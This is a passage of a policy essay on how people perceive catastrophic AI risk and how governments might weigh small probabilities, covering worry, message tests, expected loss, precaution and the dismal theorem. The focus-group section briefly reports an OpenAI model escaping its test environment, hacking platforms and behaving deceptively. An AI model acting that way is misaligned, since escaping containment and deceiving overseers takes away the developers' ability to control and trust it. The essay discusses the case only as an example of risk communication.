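The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a limited capacity for worry, so worrying more about one danger makes them worry less about others. The idea draws on *The Role of Climate Perceptions, Expectations, and Forecasts in Farmer Decision Making* (Hansen, Marx and Weber, 2004), a study of farmers in Argentina and Florida. As the Argentine farmers became more worried about the climate, they worried less about politics, although the political risks were much the same.

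Later evidence that people have a finite pool of worry is mixed. The pandemic should have been a good test because it gave almost everyone something urgent to worry about. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020. They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and respondents rated it a bigger threat than COVID-19. However, the review *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites some evidence that online discussion of climate change and attention to climate news did decline during the pandemic, so attention may be more limited than worry. Lahlou (2025), in *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI*, argues that too much information makes societies less able to think about long-term AI risks, but he presents no data.

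### Rapid growth and quiet periods

People badly underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor at each step. When a quantity grows as e^(bx) over x steps, people extrapolate it as αe^(βbx). In the 1975 experiments summarised in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, α was about 1 and β was usually below 0.2. Someone with a β of 0.2 treats a quantity that doubles at each step as if it grew by about 15% per step.

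This error matters for judging the progress of AI agents. If the length of the tasks they can complete doubles every seven months, as it did until 2025, it will grow from one hour to 32 hours in five doublings, or about three years. A person with a β of 0.2 would expect it to reach only two hours. Growth in ability is not the same as growth in danger, but people who make this error will think they have much more time to prepare than they do.

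People also tend to expect normal life to continue. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) quotes a journalist who woke in Seoul to the news that North Korea had just fired a missile. No sirens sounded, and the hotel's breakfast buffet was full. North Korea had carried out 147 missile tests between 1984 and March 2020, and South Koreans had grown calm about them because none was an attack. That calm may have been reasonable, but the diners would have looked just as calm on the morning of a real attack. By contrast, South Koreans responded quickly to COVID-19, probably because they had experienced an outbreak of another coronavirus, MERS, that caused panic there in 2015.

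### Description and experience

An experiment on gambling helps explain why people sometimes exaggerate rare events and sometimes ignore them. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 Israeli students choices between pairs of gambles. Half the students read the possible results and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen and could press each one as often as they liked to learn its results before making a choice that counted.

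In one problem, the students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble loses slightly more on average, 3.2 points. Only 36% of the students who read the description took it, compared with 72% of those who had learned by pressing buttons. Each figure comes from only 25 people, but the other five problems showed the same pattern, and the gap averaged 36 percentage points across all six. Students who read the description acted as if the rare result were more likely than it was, while those who pressed buttons acted as if it were less likely. In a later analysis of many such experiments, Hertwig and Wulff found an average gap of 18.7 percentage points for choices between a safe option and a risky one.

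The main reason is that people stop looking too soon. The students pressed the buttons a median of 15 times, or about seven times per button. Seven presses will miss a result with a 10% chance almost half the time (0.9^7 = 48%). Overall, 78% of the students saw the rare result less often than its probability implied. Researchers disagree about how much of the gap comes from these small samples and how much from the way people weigh what they have seen.

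Small samples can seriously mislead people who judge AI by experience. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 500 a year, 98% of ten-year periods would pass without one. A daily user of AI may also remember thousands of uneventful sessions, but these are poor evidence about what a more capable system might do. Reading a book on human extinction can have the opposite effect, because vivid descriptions encourage people to give rare events too much weight.

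### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

Many critics argue that warnings about future catastrophes draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfakes. In 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) by asking why people should not care about both present and future risks. But people may find that hard if their capacity for worry is limited.

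*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five news headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential risks, present harms or benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in a single newspaper style so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

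Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not lower ratings of AI's ability to cause present harms, which participants in every group thought were more likely than existential ones. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which suggests the headlines may have distracted them from those harms. But the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the third and largest experiment did not reproduce it.

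These experiments are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines does not make people care less about present harms. They do not cover years of repeated coverage or effects inside institutions. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), notes that talk of catastrophe might still affect funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. A regulator with twenty staff has to divide their time between present harms and catastrophic risks, even if its director worries about both. Critics would still need to show that the talk caused any such shift. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment some critics blame on this talk, and that the resulting boom made people worry.

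### Tests of messages about AI

Campaigners have tested which warnings move people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

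This method forces a choice, so it shows that existential risk was less compelling than jobs, but not whether it persuaded people. Three messages are also a small sample for each theme. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health average, and a weak message could have done the same to existential risk. The survey did not record whether anyone later signed a petition or contacted a politician. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they say they want to mobilise the public in favour of regulation.

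A real incident may make a distant risk more believable. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026, in which conservatives and liberals turned a dial to show their reactions to a script. In July, the script cited warnings from AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August, the researchers replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its isolated test environment, hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and others, and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident. Many were horrified, and catastrophic risks now seemed plausible to participants.

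Engagious gives no sample size and names no sponsor, and the document recommends a script for winning support for "safety guardrails". The researchers also changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the incident may not be the only reason it worked better. A message can also be persuasive without being accurate. The escape is real evidence that a model can get out of a test environment, but much weaker evidence that a model will cause a catastrophe. A single vivid example can easily make the two seem equally likely.

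The third test measured the effect of a whole event. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on his co-written book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then put questions and counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after.

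Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies developed it largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Newcomers' estimates changed most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

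The attendees chose to come to a talk with that title, so their answers do not represent the public's. They were already far more worried than the AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, whose median was 5%. There was no control group, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. Soares also gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the survey. The most useful result for anyone planning a public discussion is a warning. Newcomers felt surer of their answers after an hour with one main speaker, but the survey could not show whether they understood the question any better.

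### Whether the public or officials discount the risk

Some people object that the public is already worried, and that experts and officials are the ones who need to hear about the risk. Some evidence supports this. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI. In a 2022 survey by Coleman and colleagues, the median American put the chance of human extinction from any cause within 100 years at 5%, close to the 6% that the researchers cite for specialists. By contrast, *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee found fears about threats to human existence exaggerated, although it accepted that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out. Expert forecasters' record on AI progress shows that they have blind spots too.

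But people can worry about a risk without giving it much priority. When Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans about extinction on its own, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. When they asked 251 others to rank it among eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median person in the first group said the chance of extinction would have to reach 30% before it should come first. The public is less worried than experts about smaller disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the public's median estimate of the chance of such a disaster by 2050 was little more than half the experts'.

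Officials can discount a risk for good or bad reasons. A committee that puts present harms first may have weighed the probabilities and reached a defensible conclusion. Sunstein thinks experts generally pay better attention to probability than the public does, though he accepts that they have biases too. Officials also learn from experience, and most have never seen an AI disaster in their careers. Their incentives and those of voters add to the problem. Ministers therefore need the same information as the public, including what is uncertain.

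### Informing people before a crisis

Informing people and persuading them need different measures of success. Campaigners judge a message by how much it sways people. Trippenbach and colleagues, for instance, recommend vivid stories of present harms "regardless of how common they may be", which deliberately exploits the availability heuristic. Sunstein observes that a government can raise concern by describing the worst case and may lower it by changing the subject. These tactics might work, but they would not help anyone judge the risk.

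A public body informing people about a risk should check afterwards whether they can explain the estimate and the main arguments on each side, and it must accept the result if their concern falls. Coleman and colleagues gave some Americans a 10 to 15-minute course on multiplying the probability of an event by the harm it would do. The median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% among those who took the course and 12% among those who did not, and the course had no effect on their priorities. A campaign against extinction would consider this a failure, but an educator would first want to know whether the lower estimates reflected more careful thought.

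Numbers are easier to compare when they share a denominator and a period, so "2 in 100 by 2100" and "10 in 100 by 2100" are better than "1 in 50" and "1 in 10". With AI, officials must also say that these figures are people's judgements, because no one has counted 100 similar cases. Hertwig and Wulff describe the fact box, a small table of patients' outcomes with and without a treatment. An AI version could show the forecast risk with and without a particular safeguard. Where growth matters, officials should give the doubling time instead of the growth rate, because people make much smaller errors with it.

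Comparisons help people make sense of an unfamiliar number, especially when a neutral source provides them. In experiments that Sunstein describes, people felt much more threatened by nuclear waste than by radon, a natural radioactive gas, even when the risk was identical. The effect was as large as that of a 4,000-fold difference in actual risk. Comparisons with normal levels of risk reduced the effect, but only to the equivalent of a 2,000-fold difference. Nuclear war is a better comparison for an AI catastrophe than car crashes, which kill people a few at a time. Like an AI catastrophe, a nuclear war could kill a great many people at once, and the 2022 tournament produced estimates for both.

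People also need to know what anyone can do. Americans surveyed by Coleman and colleagues rated governments' ability to meaningfully reduce the risk of extinction at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, and ordinary citizens' at 3.0. A leaflet that only tells households to store water will therefore seem inadequate, even though stored water would be useful if a cyberattack cut off the supply. The leaflet should also explain what the government is doing and how citizens can comment on it. It may be unnecessary to frighten people first, since participants in the Engagious groups supported specific measures, such as compulsory reporting of incidents, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. However, a public body would be campaigning if it urged people to support a disputed law.

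Disagreement among experts is the hardest thing to communicate. Sunstein reports an experiment by the economist Kip Viscusi in which people received a high estimate of a risk from one source and a low estimate from another. They gave more weight to the high one, whether it came from government or industry. Sunstein concludes that presenting a wide range of views may not help. With AI, however, hiding the range would be worse, because people would soon hear the missing estimates elsewhere and trust the official source less. It is better to give the experts' reasons along with their numbers, for example that some expect smaller disasters to prompt protective laws in time and others expect AI to advance too quickly for that. Before publishing anything, officials can test the material on a random sample with a control group, then test the same people again some months later to see what they remember.

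## Deciding how much a small probability should count

Once a government has an estimate of a risk, it has to decide how much to spend or what to forbid in response. Economists, engineers and lawyers use different rules for this, and two rules can give opposite answers from the same figures. Some multiply the harm by its probability, some set a limit on the probability, and some ignore probability and look only at the outcomes.

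### Expected loss

The expected loss from an event is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. In a cost-benefit analysis, a government adopts a measure if ΔP × L > C, where ΔP is the fall in probability, L is the harm in money and C is the cost of the measure.

Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill 10% of 8 billion people, and its probability by 2100 is 2%, the median that AI experts gave in 2026 for a world of slow progress. The expected loss is 16 million deaths, or about 219,000 a year over the 73 years from 2027 to 2100. A programme that removes one hundredth of the risk saves about 2,200 expected lives a year. At $2 million a life, that is worth $4.4 billion a year, so the government should fund the programme if it costs $1 billion a year. If the probability is instead one in a million a year, the expected loss is 800 deaths a year. The same programme then saves eight expected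 lives a year, worth $16 million, so the government should turn it down.

Economists infer the value of a life from how much money people accept to take small risks. If workers want an extra $600 to face a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, 10,000 of them together receive $6 million for one expected death. Sunstein, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency used $6.1 million. Posner used $2 million when he estimated the cost of an asteroid strike that would kill 1.5 billion people.

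This method is valuable because it puts a catastrophe on the same scale as cancer and road accidents. The AI programme costs about $450,000 per expected life saved, and a finance ministry can ask whether hospitals would save more lives with the same money.

When the probability of a risk was unknown, Posner divided current spending on it by the loss it would cause. The result is the probability at which that spending would be about right. The United States was spending about $4 million a year on asteroids, and he put the loss from the strike at $3 quadrillion. The implied probability is about 1 in 800 million a year, but the estimated probability was 1 in 250,000. Parson agrees that a gap this large shows the spending was too low. Posner applied the same method to a bioterrorist attack that kills 100 million Americans. Reason, an American magazine, reports that he put the loss at $1 quadrillion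 and federal research spending at $2 billion a year, which implies a probability of 1 in 500,000.

This shortcut compares total spending with total loss, but the right amount to spend depends on how much safety the next dollar buys. Parson points out that if no measure can reduce a risk, we should spend nothing on it, however terrible it is. The method also breaks down when the probability is in dispute. Posner valued the risk from the Brookhaven collider at $500 million, enough to cancel the project's expected benefits. That value falls to $10 million with the European team's limit on the probability, and to $10,000 with the lowest Brookhaven figure. AI resembles the collider more than the asteroid because the probability of an AI catastrophe is also in dispute.

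Economists have applied cost-benefit analysis to AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values an American life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's output per head. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even without counting benefits to future generations. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) concludes that an ideal planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year even if the risk were as low as the AI researcher Yann LeCun, a well-known sceptic, believes. But that calculation assumes the money would remove the risk entirely, which nobody knows how to do.

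Officials who agree on a range of probabilities but not on a single number can calculate the probability at which a measure's benefits equal its costs. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, recommends this break-even analysis for what he calls bounded uncertainty. The $1 billion programme breaks even at about 1 in 16,000 a year, or a little under 0.5% by 2100. A minister who is sure that the risk is higher than that doesn't need to choose between 2% and 12%. The programme's effect is just as uncertain, though. If it removes only a thousandth of the risk, it breaks even at about 4.5% by 2100, so it would be worth its cost at 12% but not at 2%.

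The decision is also harder when a government faces several possible catastrophes at once. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck argue, in work summarised by the American Economic Association, that each possible catastrophe changes how much people will pay to avert the others. Protecting the power grid, for example, might change what protection against asteroids is worth. A government that assesses AI, pandemics and nuclear war separately can therefore choose the wrong set of programmes even if it gets each calculation right.

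### Limits on tolerable risk

Safety regulators often set a limit on risk instead of calculating the value of each measure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that British regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per nuclear plant per year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means taking every precaution unless its cost is out of proportion to its benefit. In the United States, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), reactor designers must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Dam regulators often use a sliding limit, so the more people a failure would kill, the less likely it must be.

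Limits protect individuals in a way that cost-benefit analysis does not. A factory that exposes ten neighbours to a high risk of death might still pass a cost-benefit test if its products are valuable enough, but it would exceed a limit on individual risk. Publishing the limit also lets citizens see what risk the authorities have accepted on their behalf.

It is hard to show that an AI system is below the limit. Aircraft engineers can test parts and count flights, but AI companies' safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for a model's abilities, which do not measure how likely harm is. xAI, for instance, focuses on events with more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Its framework refers to a "non-trivial risk" of such events, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes xAI for never putting a number on that phrase.

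*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* proposes that the board of a centralised AI project should set numerical limits, perhaps with a stricter one for irreversible loss of control than for concentration of power. It concedes that nobody can yet make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's. A regulator who strictly enforced such a limit would in effect ban those models.

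### Precaution

The precautionary principle is for decisions that cannot wait for proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes two well-known versions. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The 1998 Wingspread statement, by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if the science of cause and effect is incomplete.

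Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, finds the weaker versions of the precautionary principle sensible but argues that the stronger ones fail because precautions carry risks too. If a government bans an AI system that diagnoses cancer, some patients will die of tumours it would have found, so a strict precautionary rule forbids both the system and the ban.

*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) argues for a narrower precautionary principle, under which governments take precautions against worst cases only when these could be catastrophic. It gives three reasons: people sometimes fail to see how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is, politicians delay measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and officials may be unable to assign probabilities at all. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) adds that when harm would be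 irreversible and its likelihood is unknown, regulators should pay for the option of preventing it later. For example, a government might require data centres to install a way of cutting off a customer before anyone knows whether it will be useful.

The narrower principle does not settle how much precaution is enough. As *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains, Sunstein asks regulators who face a possible catastrophe to choose the cheapest way of reaching their goal, but not to show that the benefits exceed the costs. This helps a government choose between two ways of halving a risk, but not decide whether to halve it.

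### The least bad worst case and the smallest regret

A government that follows the maximin rule picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates the rule's appeal with a choice between two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the probabilities, the second looks wiser.

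The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin suited only special circumstances, in which people cannot judge the probabilities, care little about gains beyond what they can secure, and face outcomes they could hardly accept. AI may meet the first and third conditions, but not obviously the second. Sunstein notes that removing AI's worst cases would sacrifice extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety. A government that spent heavily to remove each of twenty uncertain catastrophes could also run out of money for ordinary dangers that have a 90% chance of happening.

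Sunstein rejects the common complaint that maximin is only for people who are infinitely risk-averse, because the complaint depends on their knowing the probabilities. He finds the rule most attractive when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's and avoiding that option sacrifices little.

Minimax regret is another rule that uses no probabilities. The regret of an option in a given situation is the difference between its result and the best result available in that situation. The government picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. This rule counts missed benefits as well as disasters, so needlessly blocking a valuable technology creates regret. Oddly, adding a third option that nobody would choose can reverse the ranking of the first two. A single extreme scenario can also determine the choice, however unlikely it is.

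### Robust decision making

Robust decision making is a way of looking for options that do acceptably across many possible futures rather than best in the most likely one. Planners first decide what counts as acceptable, then test each option in N futures and count the number n in which it passes. One simple measure of robustness is the fraction n/N.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this approach with the usual practice of predicting the main threat and preparing for it. Planners choose futures for their variety rather than their likelihood. They look for measures that are useful in many of these futures, and for cheap protection against the worst. They also agree on warning signs in advance and revise the plan when one appears. Britain's experience shows why this might be better than prediction. An influenza pandemic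 topped the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but its preparations did not account for people spreading COVID-19 without symptoms.

The choice of futures matters as much here as the choice of probability in a cost-benefit analysis. If 90 of the 100 futures contain no catastrophe, a measure that fails in every catastrophe can still score 90%. Planners can guard against this by also requiring a measure to pass in some of the worst futures, but they then have to decide how many.

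### One programme under each rule

The programme from the cost-benefit example costs $1 billion a year and removes one hundredth of the risk. The table shows what a government following each rule would do.

| Rule | Risk of 2% by 2100 | Risk of one in a million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | Fund: benefit of $4.4 billion a year | Reject: benefit of $16 million a year |
| British nuclear limits, applied to each person's risk | Fund unless the cost is out of proportion | Nothing more required |
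| Precaution against catastrophes | Fund if no cheaper measure does as much | Depends on whether the threat counts as realistic |
| Maximin | Reject | Reject |
| Minimax regret | Fund | Fund |
| Robust decision making | Fund if the programme passes in enough futures | Same, if planners keep the same futures |

The programme fails under maximin because it makes the catastrophe less likely but does not rule it out. The worst case with the programme is therefore the same catastrophe plus a cost of $1 billion a year. Only a measure that removed the worst case entirely, such as a completely effective ban, would pass. The programme does pass under minimax regret, because the regret from funding it unnecessarily is at most $73 billion by 2100, while the regret from rejecting it when it would have prevented the catastrophe is 800 million deaths.

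Whether the risk passes a tolerable-risk limit depends on what the limit measures. If the catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening by 2100, each person's chance of dying in it is about 1 in 36,500 a year, which falls between the two British limits. But the chance of the catastrophe itself is about 1 in 3,650 a year, nearly three times the American limit for a core meltdown, which would kill far fewer people. A limit that falls as the number of deaths rises would be stricter still. If a regulator allowed a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of killing 100 people and divided that limit by ten for every tenfold increase in deaths, the limit for 800 million deaths would be 1 in 80 billion a year, and a risk of one in a million would be much too high.

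Expected loss and individual limits take the estimated probability into account, while maximin and minimax regret ignore it. Ignoring the probability is reasonable when nobody has any idea what it is, but a rule that does so is unsuitable for someone who cares whether the annual risk is 2% or one in a million.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

A deeper problem with expected loss is that under some conditions it has no finite value. The economist Martin Weitzman showed this in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) and called the result the dismal theorem.

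The argument starts with the assumption that losses hurt more as people get poorer. In a standard version, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, and its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Planners also have to estimate how widely outcomes vary from a limited number of observations, few or none of which are disasters. Allowing for errors in that estimate raises the probability of extreme outcomes. The resulting distribution has a "fat tail", meaning that probabilities shrink slowly as outcomes get worse.

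Whether the expected loss is finite depends on how fast the probability shrinks as the harm grows. Suppose each step towards disaster is ten times as bad as the last. If each step is also a hundred times less likely, the steps add 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on to the expected loss, and the total approaches about 1.11. If each is only ten times less likely, every step adds 1 and the total grows without limit. In Weitzman's model, the harm grows fast enough to make the expected loss infinite, however many observations the planners collect.

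Weitzman avoided the conclusion that society should spend everything it has by limiting the harm with λ, the value of civilisation's survival relative to yearly consumption. But how much to spend then depends on λ, which nobody knows how to measure. In his example, the chance of a life-ending catastrophe is 0.5%. If λ is 1,000, people would give up 83% of their consumption to avoid it. If λ is 100, roughly the value of an individual life in the same units, his formula gives 33%.

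The economist William Nordhaus replied in the same year with *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), in which he argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He set out a simpler version in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). In this version, α measures how strongly people dislike risk, and k measures how quickly the probability of extreme losses falls as the losses get larger. The average value of an extra dollar becomes infinite only if α is at least k + 1. Nordhaus studied falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and took k to be about 3. On that estimate, α would have to be at least 4, whereas Weitzman used 2.

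Nordhaus also observed that the theorem does not include any policy. If no measure can prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes should not affect the choice between measures, however bad they are. This is a strong objection to using the theorem to support a particular programme.

His data are less reassuring for AI than for climate change. They record national slumps, mostly from wars and swings in commodity prices, while the rest of the world carried on. He could also use ice cores to put an upper limit on how much the climate might warm, but AI has no such record. Both men thought the problem might extend to machines. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among other possible catastrophes, although he thought climate change more worrying. Nordhaus mentioned "robotic enslavement".

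In the AI programme example, the harm has a limit. If all 8 billion people alive died, the loss would be $16 quadrillion at $2 million each. The total can grow without limit only if the analyst also counts something open-ended, such as every future generation. Whether the theorem matters for AI therefore depends partly on the ethical question of what to count.

### Pascal's mugging

A government that always multiplies probability by harm might pay for protection against any threat that someone describes as big enough. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an immense reward tomorrow. If your wallet holds $100 and you think there is a one in a trillion chance that he is telling the truth, the deal looks good once he promises more than $100 trillion. He can make up for a lower probability by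 promising a larger reward.

Nordhaus gives an example closer to public policy. Under the usual assumptions about risk, a society would pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid, no matter how small the chance that it would hit.

One reply is to ignore any probability below a cut-off. Posner took a step in this direction by reducing the value of a life a hundredfold for risks of death below one in a million, though Parson found none of his reasons persuasive. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Britain's National Security Risk Assessment excludes risks that officials judge less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. A cut-off is easy to apply, but the result depends on how officials divide up the risks. A 1 in 20,000 risk of AI catastrophe would be included as a single entry but excluded if officials split it into ten routes of 1 in 200,000 each. Weitzman objected that treating small, imprecise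 probabilities as exactly zero only avoids the problem.

Decision-makers can also set an upper limit on the loss they assign to any outcome. If the limit is $16 quadrillion, removing a one in a trillion chance of an outcome is worth at most $16,000, whatever the stranger says. Nordhaus favours such a limit, and notes that societies tolerate tiny risks of ruin when prevention would be extremely expensive. Philosophers who give great weight to future generations will object that any harm beyond the limit counts for nothing.

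The third reply is that many estimates for AI are not tiny. In the 2022 tournament, even the superforecasters gave about 2%, the figure used in the example, and the sceptics in its follow-up gave 0.12% for an existential catastrophe. These estimates may be wrong, but they are high enough to matter even without an astronomical number of victims. The programme in the example has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe this century, and governments routinely buy protection against less likely events.

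This reply does not cover every claim about AI. The superforecasters' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2030, one in a million, really is tiny. High stakes also don't justify paying for a grant when its claimed effect is so small that nobody can tell whether it makes extinction more or less likely. An example is a small grant said to lower the risk of extinction by one part in a trillion and justified by counting trillions of future people.

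### The costs of caution

Every rule gives a better answer if the analyst includes the downsides of caution, the most obvious of which is delay. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who argues that AI's benefits are certain while experts do not agree that existential risks are real. The benefits of the most advanced systems are also forecasts, but they could be large. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent 1% of those deaths, a year's delay would result in 600,000 additional deaths, nearly three times the 219,000 expected deaths a year in the example.

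That comparison favours speed only if the delay achieves nothing lasting. If a year of safety work cut the total risk from 2% to 1%, it would save 8 million expected lives. Supporters and opponents of a pause often agree that both the benefits and the danger are real. They disagree about whether the extra time would make AI safer or only postpone the danger.

Caution can also create new risks. Strict rules in one country might push development to a country with weaker rules, and a ban on AI tools for finding software flaws would hurt defenders if attackers ignored it. Past warnings are also a reason for some humility. Sunstein notes that advocates of maximin once used nuclear power and genetically modified crops as leading examples, and that both examples now look badly out of date.

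The third drawback is the potential for abuse of power. A government that can shut down a data centre to contain a dangerous model can also use that power against a newspaper or a political opponent. Moving all advanced AI work into one secure project might reduce the risk of an accident but increase the risk that a few people seize control. Mengesha and colleagues include a rule under which governments worried about such harms adopt only powers whose use requires the state to spend money and effort but endangers no one else. Time limits and court review can reduce the danger from stronger powers, but they may also slow the response in an emergency.

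### Technical choices and value judgements

Experts are best placed to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, how much a programme would reduce that probability and what the programme would cost. They can also check whether a conclusion still holds when the assumptions change, and whether extreme outcomes dominate the calculation. They will often disagree, but evidence could in principle show that one of them is wrong.

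Evidence cannot determine how much a society should pay to save a life, whether 800 million deaths in one event are worse than the same number spread over a century, or how much future generations should count. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a common choice in economics, a death in 2100 counts for about one ninth as much as a death in 2027. An economist can calculate that fraction and report what interest rates people accept for their savings, but whether to apply the discount to lives is an ethical question.

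Some choices that look technical contain value judgements. An official who drops every risk below 1 in 100,000 a year has decided to leave the public unprotected against those risks. One who selects the futures for a robustness test has decided which dangers deserve consideration. If these decisions appear only in an appendix, citizens cannot easily challenge them. A government can instead publish the results under several decision rules and state which assumptions change the conclusion.

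Officials also have an interest in the outcome, because they may have to justify a programme's cost within a year but never have to answer for a disaster in 2070. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and governments the most responsible for dealing with them. Those who would bear most of the harm therefore don't make the decisions. Officials can at least ask them which risks they would accept and in return for what.

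## What surveys say about acceptable risk

Surveys can show which trade-offs between risk and benefit people say they would prefer. To measure how much risk people accept, researchers have to tell them how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, over what period, and what they would get in return. Few polls on AI do this. Most ask whether people are worried or support a policy, which doesn't show whether they would accept a 1% chance of catastrophe or only one in a million.

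### The Australian survey

In 2025, University of Queensland researchers ran the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), which asked people about specific levels of risk. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports the results from 933 Australians. Of these, 94% said AI systems should be at least as safe as commercial aviation. To cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay. Half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe even if AI solved climate change and lengthened lives by 20 years.

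Respondents to the delay question had to accept two disputed figures, the 5% risk and the tenfold cut. If both are right, the majority's answer is easy to defend. If the catastrophe would kill 800 million people, lowering its probability from 5% to 0.5% would save 36 million lives in expectation. If advanced AI would otherwise prevent 600,000 deaths a year, as in the earlier example, a ten-year delay would result in 6 million more deaths and a 50-year delay in 30 million. But respondents were told to assume that a delay would reduce the risk, so their answers don't show whether they believe it would, which is the main point in dispute.

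Self-interest does not explain why half of respondents refused a 1% risk. For someone with 40 years left to live, a 1% chance of death shortens life by about five months on average, and the offer was 20 extra years. Those who refused may have been thinking of their children, objected to anyone gambling with other people's lives, or doubted that the benefits would arrive. The public was divided on this point, as the other half did not rule out a 1% risk.

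The answers also do not imply a single limit on acceptable risk. Most respondents demanded that AI meet commercial aviation's safety standard, but also supported a ten-year delay that would leave a 0.5% risk. With 800 million deaths at stake, that risk spread over 75 years amounts to about 53,000 expected deaths a year, some 350 times the toll of commercial aviation. Respondents were not necessarily confused, since nobody offered them a delay that would meet the aviation standard. They may have chosen the safer option each time.

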